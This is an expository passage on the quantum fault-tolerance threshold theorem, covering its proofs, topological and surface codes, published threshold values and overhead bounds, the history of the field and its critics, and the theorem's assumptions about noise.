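The recursion treats a logical gate as a physical gate with a lower error rate, which is not quite true.

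A gate can fail because of an earlier fault. Suppose a fault in one correction circuit leaves a single error in a block, and the next gate also has a single fault. The block then has two errors, which is more than the seven-qubit code can correct, although neither circuit had more than one fault.

Aliferis and colleagues solved this by grouping each logical gate with the corrections both before and after it, a unit they call an extended rectangle. They proved that a gate works whenever its extended rectangle contains at most one fault. There are two cases:

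- If the fault is in the correction before the gate, that correction passes on at most one error. Everything afterwards is free of faults, so the next correction removes the error.
- If the fault comes later, the block entering the gate has no errors. The fault can then leave at most one error in the output of each block.

The constant C in the recursion is the number of pairs of locations in the largest extended rectangle.

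Neighboring extended rectangles share a correction circuit, so they do not fail independently. Three faults, one of them in the shared circuit, can put two faults in each rectangle. Aliferis and colleagues count this as one failure instead of two. They check whether the earlier rectangle would still have two faults without the shared circuit, and if not, they count only the later one as failed.

The other difficulty, as *Understanding Quantum Information and Computation* points out, is that logical errors need not follow the same noise model as the physical errors. The damage from a failed rectangle can depend on which errors were already in the block, so failures at different places can be correlated.

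To handle this, Aliferis and colleagues imagine placing a perfect decoder, which turns a block back into a single qubit, at the end of the circuit. They then move it step by step towards the beginning. Every good rectangle that the decoder passes turns into a perfect gate, and every bad one turns into a faulty gate. This leaves a circuit one level lower that has only a few faults, and the same argument applies to it. The faults in this smaller circuit may have correlated effects, but the proof already allows a faulty location to do anything and relies only on how rarely faults occur together.

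Many pairs of faults are harmless, so counting all pairs underestimates the threshold. Aliferis and colleagues used a computer to count the harmful pairs for the seven-qubit code and proved that the threshold is at least 2.73 × 10⁻⁵.

They published this in the mid-2000s, about nine years after the first threshold results. Knill and colleagues had used essentially the same criterion in 1996 but, according to Aliferis and colleagues, had not proved that it gives a lower bound on the threshold. Before then, nobody had published a proof for concatenated codes that correct only one error, even for classical computers. Earlier proofs had established the theorem using codes that correct at least two errors, which can correct one leftover error and one new fault together.

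### The first proofs

The first threshold result, by Knill and Laflamme in August 1996, covered only storage and showed that concatenated codes can preserve an unknown qubit indefinitely with high, though not perfect, accuracy. Within months, four groups had extended this to computation by combining concatenation with fault-tolerant gates. Knill, Laflamme and Zurek announced their version in October in *Threshold Accuracy for Quantum Computation*. Aharonov and Ben-Or followed in November. Alexei Kitaev in Moscow and Preskill's group at Caltech, which included Gottesman, reached the result independently.

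Knill and colleagues used the seven-qubit code. Instead of Shor's Toffoli construction, they prepared ancillas in the state

cos(π/8)|0⟩ + sin(π/8)|1⟩

and used them to complete the set of gates. A quick count shows where their threshold comes from. The largest logical gate acts on 14 qubits, and each of these takes part in about 86 operations before an error there can be removed. That makes 1,204 locations and about 725,000 pairs, so the threshold is somewhat above 10⁻⁶. Their careful count gave about 2 × 10⁻⁶ if waiting qubits have no errors and about 10⁻⁶ if they do.

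They also relaxed the assumption that faults are independent. Their main random model requires only that the probability of any k particular locations all failing is at most pᵏ. A second model, which they call monotonic, covers nonrandom errors, such as gates that always rotate a qubit slightly too far. It limits the amplitudes of the errors instead of their probabilities, and requires that the amplitudes of different combinations of faults do not reinforce one another too strongly.

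The threshold has the same numerical value in the monotonic model, but it is much harder to meet because it limits the amplitude of an error, and the probability is the square of the amplitude. An over-rotation of about a tenth of a degree causes a flip with probability 10⁻⁶, but to keep the amplitude of the flip below 10⁻⁶, the over-rotation has to be below about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

Aharonov and Ben-Or proved the most general of the early results. Their proof separates sparse patterns of faults from all others. A lowest-level circuit is undamaged if it contains only a few faults, and a higher-level circuit is undamaged if it contains only a few damaged lower-level circuits. A pattern is sparse if all the highest-level circuits are undamaged. Below the threshold, the probability of a pattern that is not sparse quickly becomes negligible as levels are added. The harder part of the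 proof is showing that sparse faults leave only sparse errors. Similar ideas had appeared in earlier work on classical machines.

They extended the result in several directions:

- **General noise.** Every location may suffer any operation that differs from the ideal one by at most a small amount. They expand this noise into a sum over patterns of faults and show that the patterns that are not sparse contribute almost nothing.
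- **Correlated errors.** The result still holds if errors are correlated, provided the correlations fall exponentially with distance and time.
- **Neighboring qubits only.** The qubits can form a line in which gates act only on neighbors. Swap gates bring distant qubits together without spreading errors too far.
- **No measurements.** The computer never has to measure its qubits or use a classical computer during the calculation. This is useful for machines in which measurement is difficult, and it shows that quantum gates alone are enough.

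Besides ordinary codes, Aharonov and Ben-Or used a new family that encodes the data in polynomials. The logical value is the polynomial's value at zero, and each physical particle holds the polynomial's value at a different point. The code uses a superposition of all suitable polynomials, so no small group of particles carries any information about the logical value, and noise that reaches only a small group cannot destroy it. Aharonov and Ben-Or estimated the threshold for these codes at about 10⁻⁶, assuming that measurement and classical processing are available and that any two qubits can interact.

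Kitaev's proof covered independent random errors and used Shor's Toffoli gate. According to Knill and colleagues, its method of measuring the syndrome was less efficient than theirs and gave a much lower threshold.

The Caltech group estimated the threshold by tracking the error rates for gates and for waiting qubits separately from level to level. In a simplified version by Preskill, only controlled-NOT gates fail, and the computer corrects each block after every eight gates. One level turns an error rate of ε into 684ε², which gives a threshold of about 1.5 × 10⁻³. The fuller calculation, which includes imperfect ancillas, gave about 10⁻⁴ if most errors come from gates and about 10⁻⁵ if most come from waiting. These are estimates, not proven bounds, because the equations leave out some of the correlations that arise when blocks interact repeatedly. Gottesman also showed that fault-tolerant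 gates exist for every stabilizer code, so the theorem is not limited to a few special codes.

### Topological codes

Kitaev also found a different way to reach a threshold, which he described in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation by anyons*. His method uses one large code instead of levels of small ones, and every check involves only a few neighboring qubits, however large the code is.

In the toric code, the qubits are on the edges of a square grid. Opposite sides of the grid join up, so that it forms the surface of a torus, the shape of a ring doughnut. A grid with d points in each direction has 2d² edges and therefore 2d² qubits. There are two kinds of check, each on four qubits:

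- For each square, the computer measures the parity of the four qubits around it. This finds bit flips.
- For each point, it measures the corresponding parity, after Hadamard gates, of the four qubits that meet there. This finds phase flips.

A square and a point share either no edges or two, so the checks do not disturb one another. Two of the 2d² checks are redundant, because the results for all the squares always multiply to +1, as do the results for all the points. The remaining 2d² − 2 checks leave two logical qubits, which have four basis states. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) describes these as the four ground states of the system.

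A single bit flip changes the checks of the two squares on either side of the qubit's edge. If neighboring qubits also flip, they form a chain, and only the checks at its two ends change. The decoder, a classical program, receives the locations of these ends but not the chain itself, so it has to guess a chain that connects them, usually the shortest.

The decoder does not have to guess the exact chain. If the real and guessed chains together form a loop that can shrink to a point, the loop has no effect on the data and the error is fully corrected, just as phase flips on different qubits of a block in the nine-qubit code have the same correction. If the loop goes all the way around the torus, it changes the logical qubit, and no check detects this. The shortest such loop has d edges, so d is the code's distance, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can change the data undetected.

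A simple count shows why there is a threshold. Assume for now that the checks themselves never fail. If the decoder always picks the smallest possible correction, it can complete a loop around the torus only if noise has already flipped at least half of the loop's qubits. A loop can continue in at most three directions at each step, so there are about 3ᵈ loops of length d from any starting point. There are at most 2ᵈ ways to choose which of a loop's qubits the noise flipped. The probability of a logical error through that starting point is therefore at most about

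3ᵈ × 2ᵈ × p^(d/2) = (36p)^(d/2)

If p is below 1/36, or about 2.8%, this falls exponentially as d increases. Longer loops add even less, and there are too few starting points to offset this decrease. The count includes many loops that cannot occur, so the true threshold is higher, at about 11% under these assumptions. *Topological quantum memory* relates this threshold to a phase transition in a model of a disordered magnet.

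For odd d, noise has to cause at least (d + 1)/2 errors to defeat the decoder. Researchers therefore often describe the logical error rate with the approximate formula

p_L ≈ A (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2)

where A is a constant. Each increase of d by two multiplies the logical error rate by another factor of p/p_th.

The checks can also give wrong results, so the computer repeats them about d times and looks for changes from one round to the next. A wrong result shows up as two successive changes at the same place. The decoder then connects these changes in three dimensions, two of space and one of time. This procedure replaces the repeated syndrome measurements and elaborate ancillas of Shor's scheme.

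Hardware is easier to build on a flat chip than on a torus, so most designs use the surface code, a flat version of the toric code with edges. A common layout stores one logical qubit in d² data qubits and uses d² − 1 ancillas. If p is 10⁻³, the threshold is 1% and A is one, a logical error rate of 10⁻¹² requires a distance of 23, or 1,057 qubits in total. The concatenated code in the table above could not work on this hardware, because its threshold is ten times lower than p.

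The formula is only a rough guide. In simulations of the surface code at p = 0.2%, *Approximating optimal decoding of quantum LDPC codes with narrow frontiers* (2026) found that the logical error rate fell by a factor of about eight or nine, depending on the decoder, each time the distance increased by two. With a threshold of 1%, the formula gives a factor of five.

### How high the threshold is

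The theorem guarantees that a threshold exists, but its value depends on the code, the circuits, the decoder and the noise model. Some published values are proven lower bounds, and others come from simulations or approximate calculations.

| Scheme | Threshold per operation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-qubit code, Knill and colleagues | about 10⁻⁶ | counting pairs of faults |
| Seven-qubit code, Caltech group | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | approximate calculation |
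| Seven-qubit code, Aliferis and colleagues | at least 2.7 × 10⁻⁵ | proof |
| Bacon–Shor code | at least 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ | proof |
| Surface code | at least 7.4 × 10⁻⁴ | proof |
| Discarding faulty ancillas | at least 1.04 × 10⁻³ | proof |
| Surface code | about 1% | simulation |
| Discarding faulty ancillas, Knill | about 3% | simulation |

The Bacon–Shor code, a relative of Shor's nine-qubit code, improved on the seven-qubit code's threshold bound because its checks need much simpler circuits, in which faults have fewer chances to combine. *Level Reduction and the Quantum Threshold Theorem* gives fault-tolerant circuits for it.

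Knill's scheme moves most of the risk of error from the data to the ancillas. The computer prepares complicated ancilla states in an error-detecting code and discards any state in which it finds an error, so only states that pass the checks interact with the data. Detecting an error is easier than correcting it, so the scheme can tolerate far more noise, but its overhead is enormous. If each gate fails 3% of the time, a preparation with 100 gates is free of faults in only about 5% of attempts, and most attempts are wasted.

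Aliferis and colleagues proved a threshold for this kind of scheme in *Accuracy threshold for postselected quantum computation*, but their bound is about 30 times lower than Knill's figure and applies only to independent random faults, not to strongly correlated ones. Throwing states away makes correlations more dangerous, because faults that are very rare overall can be common among the few states that pass.

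For the surface code, *Decoder Dependence in Surface-Code Threshold Estimation* (2026) compares earlier results, including simulations from 2011 that gave thresholds of 1.1% to 1.4% and a proof from 2012 that works for error rates below 7.4 × 10⁻⁴. *The Quantum Internet (Technical Version)* (2025) gives a typical figure of slightly less than 1%. The proven bound is less than a tenth of the simulated values. Both can be correct, because a proof has to allow for the worst case at several steps, while a simulation measures how often a particular decoder fails.

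Published thresholds are comparable only if they were calculated under the same assumptions about the checks. *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds* (2026) trained a neural network to decode the surface code. It found a threshold of about 17% with perfect checks and random errors of all three types, and about 4%, with a large uncertainty, when the checks could give wrong results. The values near 1% also account for errors in the gates that carry out the checks, so they are the relevant ones for building a computer.

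Newer codes come close to the surface code's error tolerance while using fewer data qubits per logical qubit. *Independent Trivariate Bicycle Codes* (2026) presents two codes that each store six logical qubits, one using 84 data qubits at distance 10 and the other using 140 at distance 14. Surface codes would need 600 and 1,176 data qubits to store six logical qubits at those distances. In simulations with faulty gates, the new codes broke even with unprotected qubits at error rates of 0.53% and 0.59%. Each break-even point applies to one code of a fixed size, so it is not the theorem's threshold.

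### How small the overhead can be

Concatenated codes and surface codes use more physical qubits per logical qubit as computations get longer. In 2013, Gottesman showed that this ratio can stay constant if the computation uses enough logical qubits. His construction uses quantum low-density parity-check codes, in which each check involves only a few qubits and each qubit belongs to only a few checks, however large the code block. A large block can hold many logical qubits, which share the redundancy needed for reliability.

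Gottesman's scheme saved qubits at the expense of time. It is hard to act on one logical qubit in a crowded block without disturbing the rest, so the gates had to take turns, and the running time grew by a polynomial factor. Several groups have since reduced this factor:

- Tamiya, Koashi and Yamasaki (2024), in *Polylog-time- and constant-space-overhead fault-tolerant quantum computation*, brought it down to a power of a logarithm, even when the classical processing takes time.
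- Nguyen and Pattison (2024), in *Quantum fault tolerance with constant-space and logarithmic-time overheads*, brought it down to almost a single logarithm.
- Han and Liu (2026), in *Purely-logarithmic-time- and constant-space-overhead fault-tolerant quantum computation*, removed the last small factors, so that each step of the ideal circuit takes a time proportional to the logarithm of the circuit's size divided by the permitted error.

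Han and Liu's design processes the logical qubits of each block in batches, moving one batch at a time into a form in which many gates can act at once and then moving it back. They assume that any two qubits can interact and that classical computation is free of errors, but they count the time it takes. These results describe how the resources needed grow for very large computations, and the constant factors may be too large for real machines.

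The overhead cannot disappear completely. Bharti, Haug and Tanggara (2026), in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation cannot be achieved with constant spacetime overhead*, considered a simple kind of noise that erases each qubit with probability p at every step and reveals which qubits it has erased. If a memory uses n physical qubits, all of them vanish in the same step with probability pⁿ, and nothing can then recover the data. Over S steps, the chance that this happens is about Spⁿ. To keep it below ε, the memory needs at least about

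n = log(S/ε) / log(1/p)

physical qubits, however clever the code is. For a billion steps, an error of 0.1% and a 1% chance of erasure, this is six qubits. The bound holds even if correction is perfect and the computer changes its strategy in response to measurements.

This minimum is for the whole memory and not for each logical qubit, so logical qubits can share it. With K logical qubits, Bharti and colleagues found that the lowest possible cost, relative to storing the same number of perfect qubits, grows as

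1 + log(S/ε)/K

up to a constant factor. In the same example, the expression is about 29 for one logical qubit, 1.9 for 32 and 1.03 for 1,024. A computation that uses many qubits at once, such as factoring, can therefore keep its relative overhead constant. One that keeps a few qubits coherent for a very long time cannot.

### Gaps in the proofs

The proofs are long, and researchers have found missing steps in some of them years later. Tamiya and colleagues filled a gap in the earlier arguments for constant-overhead schemes, which had not fully justified analyzing a large fault-tolerant circuit one small part at a time. One of the most widely studied designs for a quantum computer combines the surface code with magic state distillation, which purifies many noisy ancillas into a few good ones to supply the gates outside the Clifford group. Yet *Composable Quantum Fault-Tolerance* (2025) gives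 what its authors believe is the first explicit proof that this design has a constant threshold.

The results turned out to be correct despite both gaps. Still, *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) recommends checking the central threshold arguments with proof assistants, programs that verify every step of a proof, because large investments depend on those arguments. It recommends particular care with the constants and the exact assumptions about noise.

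*QECert* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify Knill and Laflamme's condition for correctable errors, the properties of many families of codes, and thresholds for distilling magic states. Its list of main results does not include a threshold theorem for a complete quantum computation.

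## What physicists and computer scientists each contributed, and how the critics responded

Researchers went from Unruh's pessimistic calculation of June 1994 to the first threshold theorems in about two and a half years. Most of them were new to quantum computing. They came from coding theory, atomic physics, cosmology, quantum communication and theoretical computer science, and no single field had all the ideas they needed.

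### From Santa Fe to the first codes

Several physicists first heard about Shor's algorithm at the Santa Fe conference in May 1994. Wojciech Zurek of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a leading theorist of decoherence, had invited Unruh, according to Unruh's oral history interview with Zierler, *William G. Unruh* (2021). Zurek also talked his colleague Raymond Laflamme into making the 45-minute drive. None of the three was a computer scientist. Unruh had written his doctorate under the relativity theorist John Wheeler, and Zurek had later worked for Wheeler. Laflamme had studied under Stephen Hawking and then worked with Unruh in Vancouver for two years.

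Science News' *Quantum experts discuss the measurement problem* is a transcript from the last day of the conference. Most of it is about what happens in a quantum measurement, but one participant asked what the discussion meant for building quantum computers. John Denker of Bell Labs answered that these computers would probably need many nondemolition measurements, which determine one property of a system without disturbing that property. Syndrome measurements are of this type.

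Asher Peres also took part that day. In 1985, he had published the three-qubit bit-flip code, but he designed it for ordinary calculations on quantum components, where phase errors don't matter. Shor learned of it only after publishing his own code.

Unruh posted his paper on 9 June, three weeks after the conference. Shor gave the first answer in 1995. He had majored in mathematics at Caltech, where he took several physics courses, and then studied applied mathematics at MIT. He had never taken a course on error-correcting codes, but he knew the basics from working in the mathematics center at Bell Labs, where Hamming had invented his code. The repetition code and concatenation were standard tools there. Shor's new idea was to use the Hadamard gate to deal with phase flips. He then applied the idea to the Hamming code and showed the resulting seven-qubit code to his colleague Robert Calderbank,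 a mathematician who specialized in codes. Together they extended it to the whole CSS family.

Andrew Steane found the seven-qubit code and the same general construction at Oxford. He was an atomic physicist and, as APS Physics' *Correcting Quantum Computer Errors* notes, not mainly a theorist. He started from interference between several particles, where, as DiVincenzo and Loss explain, an entangled state stores the encoded data. He then used the same classical coding theory as the mathematicians at Bell Labs to turn this into working codes.

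### From single codes to a threshold

Two groups, one at Los Alamos and one at IBM, then used computers to search for a smaller code, and both found a five-qubit code. The two versions looked quite different, but simple transformations turn one into the other.

The IBM group had been working on teleportation, which its member Charles Bennett and others had invented in 1993. In teleportation, two people who share an entangled pair of particles use it to transfer a quantum state from one to the other. Noise usually damages the pairs during distribution. Bennett, David DiVincenzo and their colleagues were looking for ways to purify them, so that the two people could measure some of the pairs, compare results, and end up with fewer but better pairs. Shor's paper appeared during this work, and DiVincenzo told APS Physics that it was "revelatory". The group showed that any purification method in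 which messages travel in only one direction can be turned into a quantum code, and that any quantum code can be turned into such a method.

William Wootters, who collaborated with Bennett on purification, had published the no-cloning theorem with Zurek. The theorem had seemed to rule out quantum error correction, which both men later helped to develop.

Shor still wanted to know why the five-qubit code worked. He decided to find its symmetry group, the set of transformations that leave the code unchanged, and asked the Bell Labs mathematician Neil Sloane how to do it. Sloane recommended a program called MAGMA and gave Shor an example he had written to calculate the size of a group from Sloane's own research. Both groups had 5,160,960 elements, and they turned out to be the same group. Following up this coincidence, Shor, Sloane, Calderbank and Eric Rains arrived at stabilizer codes. Daniel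 Gottesman, a physics student at Caltech, discovered them at the same time.

The threshold theorem addresses how the required resources grow as the problem gets larger, a typical question in computer science. Both physicists and computer scientists proved versions of it. The Los Alamos group consisted of two physicists, Zurek and Laflamme, and the mathematician Emanuel Knill. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, they began soon after Shor's discovery by asking whether a computer could correct the errors that decoherence causes. In Jerusalem, Dorit Aharonov, who worked in both physics and computer science, wrote a proof with the computer scientist Michael Ben-Or. It drew on earlier work on unreliable classical machines but also covered a physicist's general model of noise. Alexei Kitaev, a physicist in Moscow, had heard about the factoring algorithm but couldn't get Shor's paper, so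 he worked out a different algorithm himself.

Physicists mainly contributed the problem, the models of noise and an understanding of entanglement. Mathematicians and computer scientists contributed codes, group theory and proofs about large computations. Several of the most important steps came from people who knew some of both. Shor thinks he understood an early talk on quantum computing better than other computer scientists did because he had taken physics courses, and Steane was a physicist who used coding theory. The main critics were all physicists. Their published calculations were about noise and hardware, and none used coding theory, which supplied much of the solution.

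### Discoveries made more than once

Different people made most of the main discoveries independently at about the same time.

| Result | Discoverers |
|---|---|
| Seven-qubit code and CSS codes | Shor and Calderbank; Steane |
| Five-qubit code | Laflamme and colleagues; Bennett, DiVincenzo and colleagues |
| Stabilizer codes | Calderbank, Rains, Shor and Sloane; Gottesman |
| Threshold for computation | Knill, Laflamme and Zurek; Aharonov and Ben-Or; Kitaev; Preskill's group; Christof Zalka |

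This suggests that the problem was ready to be solved. Classical coding theory was 45 years old, physicists had studied entanglement for even longer, and Shor's algorithm suddenly gave many people a reason to combine the two. In an undated press release from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Laflamme said that only two years earlier, the inability to correct errors had been the main problem for quantum computers.

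Shor and Steane independently worked out that quantum error correction was possible, but most of the other discoveries were less independent than they look. The later groups already knew it was possible, and often asked the same next question with the same tools. Several of the threshold proofs also built on Shor's fault-tolerant circuits. The duplicate discoveries are therefore good evidence that the later steps were within reach once the first codes existed, but weaker evidence that the first code was bound to appear when it did.

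### Did the critics help?

In a 1997 volume honoring Landauer's seventieth birthday, DiVincenzo and Loss write that his criticism led Shor and Steane to ask whether a quantum computer could restore a drifting state. Given the occasion, they may have been generous to him. There is better evidence for Shor, who thanked Landauer and Unruh for their skepticism in his 1996 paper on fault tolerance. For Steane, the only evidence is DiVincenzo and Loss's account. They also mention others who were already working along similar lines, including Bennett's group. In 1994, for example, André Berthiaume, David Deutsch and Richard Jozsa had proposed running several copies of a computation side by side and using their symmetry to suppress errors.

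Unruh influenced Laflamme more directly. Laflamme says in the podcast Conversations at the Perimeter that his first project on quantum computing was an attempt to prove that it would never work. After a couple of months he found Unruh's preprint, which used exactly the same method. He was annoyed at losing the result, and as a researcher in Vancouver he had got used to Unruh arguing against every idea he proposed. So he set out to refute Unruh's paper, and "stumbled into quantum error correction". The same story appears in a Scientific Computing World profile, *From correcting errors to building quantum computers*, but that account also comes from Laflamme. The story explains how he came to the field but not how the field began, because Shor and Steane published their codes before the Los Alamos group published its theory.

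Landauer also influenced hardware design. Partly in response to his complaint that theorists described no apparatus, DiVincenzo and Seth Lloyd each proposed a physical device, although by 1997 DiVincenzo thought both proposals looked naive. He and Loss judged that Cirac and Zoller's design for an ion-trap computer had largely passed "the Landauer test". They also listed five requirements for any quantum computer, including that a qubit should keep its state about a million times longer than a gate takes, a figure they took from the threshold results.

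Other objections led to additions to the theory. Plenio and Knight pointed out that an ion could leak into a third state that the computer's gates do not affect. Preskill answered in *Quantum Computing* that a simple circuit can detect the leak, and the computer can then replace the ion with a fresh one. The code only has to correct an error in a known place, which is easier than correcting one whose location is unknown.

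Most of this evidence comes from people on the winning side, often decades later, and Unruh warned Zierler that people are good at editing their own history. Their accounts also differ. Unruh remembers Shor giving a talk at Santa Fe, but Shor says he couldn't attend, and Laflamme remembers Vazirani as the speaker. Shor credits two groups and Kitaev with the threshold theorem, while Preskill's list from the time also includes his own group and Zalka.

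There is also no comparable record of researchers whom the critics discouraged from entering the field. The sources show that criticism motivated Shor and Laflamme, but not how much longer the discoveries would have taken without it. The many duplicate discoveries suggest that it might not have been much longer.

### The letters in *Physics Today*

Haroche and Raimond's article appeared in August 1996, the same month as the first threshold result. Christopher Monroe and David Wineland, who had built the ion-trap gate the article discussed, replied in the November issue. They called Haroche and Raimond's pessimism premature, since the important algorithms were only a couple of years old and the experiments less than a year old.

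Their main argument relied on a figure that Shor had given them. Haroche and Raimond had estimated that factoring a 400-bit number would require a ratio of qubit lifetime to gate time, R, of about 4 × 10¹¹. According to Shor, error correction might allow computations of any length once R reached a threshold somewhere between 10⁴ and 10⁸, which would reduce the requirement by a factor of at least several thousand.

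This did not settle the argument, because Haroche and Raimond's limit of about 3 × 10⁶ for ordinary optical gates lies inside Shor's range. The limit would hardly matter if the threshold was near 10⁴, but such gates could never reach a threshold near 10⁸. Knill and colleagues' first proofs, announced that autumn, required an error rate of about one in a million, or an R of about 10⁶. A machine could just about reach that in principle, even if Haroche and Raimond's limit was correct. Monroe and Wineland's own gate had an R of only about 10, but they wrote that they had built the apparatus with the least effort that would show the effect. They called the remaining difficulties "technical, not fundamental".

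In a reply published with the letter, Haroche and Raimond identified this as the basic disagreement. They remained convinced that decoherence was a fundamental obstacle because its probability rises exponentially with the size of the system. They repeated their objection that codes add errors of their own but did not discuss the threshold. They also cited Unruh's paper in support, although by his own later account he had probably changed his mind by then.

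Haroche and Raimond admitted that unforeseen technology might prove them wrong, and said that time would settle the dispute, perhaps after a decade. They called the dispute friendly. In 2012, Haroche and Wineland shared the Nobel Prize in Physics for their experiments on individual quantum systems.

### What Unruh and Landauer came to think

Unruh seems to have accepted the answer quickly. He told Zierler that Shor's and Steane's work removed most of his worries about a year after he had presented those worries at a workshop. The work surprised him because classical error correction relies on erasing information, and erasure itself causes decoherence. He remembered the new codes as avoiding this by working completely reversibly, which is not quite right, since the computer still has to erase the ancillas. The introduction to *Quantum Supremacy or Classical Control?* (Kalai and Harrow, 2012),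 a debate between a skeptic and a supporter of quantum computing, reports that Unruh is said to have given up his skepticism only after the threshold theorem. His own account is more direct evidence, although he gave it 25 years later.

Landauer took longer to persuade and never fully agreed. At a conference on 17 December 1996, he kept asking how a code could prevent small errors in the gates when it contains no information about which gate the computer was supposed to apply. A slightly wrong operation might turn one valid state into another, and the syndrome would not show the error.

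Preskill, who was on a panel there, replied in *Quantum Computing*. Suppose a faulty operation gives each physical qubit in a block a small probability ε of an error. If the code corrects one error, it takes three errors to turn one valid state into another, which has a probability of order ε³. With ε = 10⁻⁴, that is about one in a trillion. The more likely failure is two errors that lead to the wrong correction, with a probability of order ε². Both probabilities fall much faster than ε as the hardware improves. Preskill added that fault-tolerant gates form a discrete set, so a slightly wrong gate will usually cause an error that the code can detect. His reply answers Landauer's question for errors that affect the physical qubits separately, as the theory assumes.

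Landauer also warned that the technology would have little impact if it were absurdly expensive. Preskill called this a serious objection, and his only answer was to look for more uses that would justify the cost.

By September 1997, according to DiVincenzo and Loss, Landauer was impressed by error correction and thought quantum computing less hopeless than before. But he insisted that the theory had not solved all, or perhaps any, of the problems in the laboratory. DiVincenzo worked at the same company as Landauer and had helped to develop the theory, so he was well placed to know Landauer's views but was not neutral. *Quantum Computers*, a summary of press interviews from February 1997, similarly reports that Landauer admitted Shor had shown error correction to be possible but still doubted that a practical machine would ever exist.

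Landauer died in April 1999. Lloyd wrote in an obituary for Nature that Landauer still believed nobody would build a large quantum computer, although Landauer admitted that such machines had become considerably more plausible. Landauer had spent his career at IBM, where he had seen several promising computer technologies fail, including early attempts to build computers from superconducting junctions.

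## What the theorem assumes about noise, and who still objects

Landauer's last doubts were about hardware, and no theorem could remove them. The threshold theorem shows what a computer can do if its noise has certain properties, but only experiments can show whether real noise has them. Since the late 1990s, most critics have accepted the proofs but questioned the theorem's assumptions about noise.

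### What fails without each assumption

Errors have to be weak, because above the threshold each extra level of encoding causes more errors than it removes. They also can't be too strongly correlated. An event that ruins more qubits than the code can correct, like the power surge that flips every copy in a repetition code, keeps the failure rate from falling below some minimum. A larger block doesn't help if the events grow with it.

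The computer also has to act on many qubits at once. Suppose a memory has a million qubits, each with an error probability of 10⁻⁵ per step, and the machine can correct only 100 of them per step. Each qubit is then corrected once every 10,000 steps and has about a 10% chance of an error between corrections. With ten million qubits, an error between corrections is more likely than not. The number of simultaneous operations therefore has to grow in proportion to the memory.

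The theorem usually assumes a reliable classical computer as well, because choosing a repair requires logic operations. In the three-qubit bit-flip code, for example, the machine should flip the first qubit only if the first check shows a disagreement and the second does not. This is an AND operation, which Clifford gates cannot perform. Nelson, Rajakumar and Gullans (2025), in *Non-Clifford Gates are Required for Long-Term Memory*, proved that noisy Clifford circuits lose information about their input exponentially quickly, even with a supply of fresh qubits in any state. They note that the result applies only to circuits that don't use measurements during the computation to choose later operations. Aharonov and Ben-Or's measurement-free version of the threshold theorem avoids this limit by using non-Clifford gates.

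Ordinary processors make few enough errors for decoding, but they must also keep up with the incoming data. Before some logical gates, the computer must wait for the decoder to finish. If decoding a batch of data takes 10% longer than collecting it, the data that arrive during one wait make the next wait 10% longer. After 100 such gates in a row, the wait is almost 14,000 times as long as the first.

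Finally, the computer needs a steady supply of fresh ancillas. Preskill (2026) notes in the slides *Quantum error correction gets real* that a single use damages an ancilla irreparably. The discarded ancillas carry away the entropy, or disorder, that noise keeps adding to the computer.

### The limit without fresh qubits

In 1996, the year of the first threshold theorems, Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues proved in *Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation* that a noisy reversible machine with no supply of fresh bits or qubits is useful only for a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of its size. In their model, every gate is reversible, all the bits or qubits are present from the start, and noise can strike each one at every step.

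The proof for classical bits is short. A string of n known bits holds n bits of information, and a completely random string holds none. Reversible gates only rearrange the possible strings, so they leave the amount of information unchanged. If noise then flips each bit with probability p, at most a fraction (1 − 2p)² of the information survives. After m steps, the machine therefore holds at most

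n(1 − 2p)²ᵐ

bits of information. With a million bits and p = 1%, less than a thousandth of a bit remains after 513 steps. A machine with a million times as many bits reaches the same point after 855 steps, only 342 later.

Aharonov and colleagues call a circuit worthless if its first output bit is close to a coin toss whatever the input. They proved that, to avoid this, the size of a classical or quantum circuit must grow exponentially with its number of steps. They also showed that a classical machine can reach this logarithmic limit on the number of steps. For a computation of d steps, it starts with 3ᵈ copies of every bit. After each step, it takes majority votes in groups of three and keeps only the results. A computation of 20 steps needs about 3.5 billion copies of each bit.

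In this model, the pessimists were right that an isolated machine cannot return its own state to a standard one, as Landauer argued, and adding qubits gives it very little extra time. But the limit disappears if the machine can bring in fresh ancillas, which are bits or qubits in a known state, at any time. *Reversible cellular automata in presence of noise rapidly forget everything* (2021) extends the classical limit to grids of cells that all update by the same reversible rule.

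The limit also depends on the type of noise. According to *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States*, Ben-Or, Gottesman and Hassidim later found types of noise under which a machine without fresh ancillas can compute for polynomial or even exponential time. Noise that makes qubits relax to |0⟩, for example, keeps producing qubits in a known state.

### Noise with memory and long-range interactions

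Most early threshold proofs assumed that the environment keeps no memory from one gate to the next. A real environment can store a disturbance and return it later, so that errors at different times are related. In 2005, Barbara Terhal and Guido Burkard extended the theorem to a restricted kind of memory, in which each qubit had its own environment and two environments could interact only while a gate acted on their qubits. Aliferis, Gottesman and Preskill then allowed the parts of the environment to interact in any way, but still assumed that two qubits interact directly only when the computer applies a gate to them.

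Aharonov, Kitaev and Preskill, in *Fault-tolerant quantum computation with long-range correlated noise*, dropped that assumption too. In their model, every pair of qubits i and j has an unwanted interaction H_ij, which is always on and can involve the environment. They proved that computations of any length are possible if, for every qubit i and at every moment,

Σ_j ‖H_ij‖ t₀ < η₀

Here ‖H_ij‖ is the maximum strength of the interaction, t₀ is the duration of a gate, and η₀ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the computer. Each term limits the amplitude of the error that one other qubit can cause during one gate, so the sum limits the amplitude that all the other qubits can cause together. The condition does not restrict the environment's own behavior, so the environment's memory can last indefinitely.

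Whether a large machine can meet the condition depends on how fast the interactions weaken with distance. Suppose that they fall as δ/rᶻ, where r is the distance and δ is the strength at distance one, and that the qubits fill a space of D dimensions. The number of qubits at a distance of about r grows as rᴰ⁻¹, so together they contribute about

rᴰ⁻¹ × δ/rᶻ = δ rᴰ⁻¹⁻ᶻ

In a machine of unlimited size, the sum over all distances stays finite only if z is greater than D, which is 2 on a flat chip. Interactions that fall as 1/r³, like those between magnetic dipoles, add up to about 9δ on a square grid of any size. With 1/r², every tenfold increase in the chip's width adds about 14δ, so a large enough chip breaks the condition. Error correction might still work on such a chip, because the condition is sufficient but may not be necessary.

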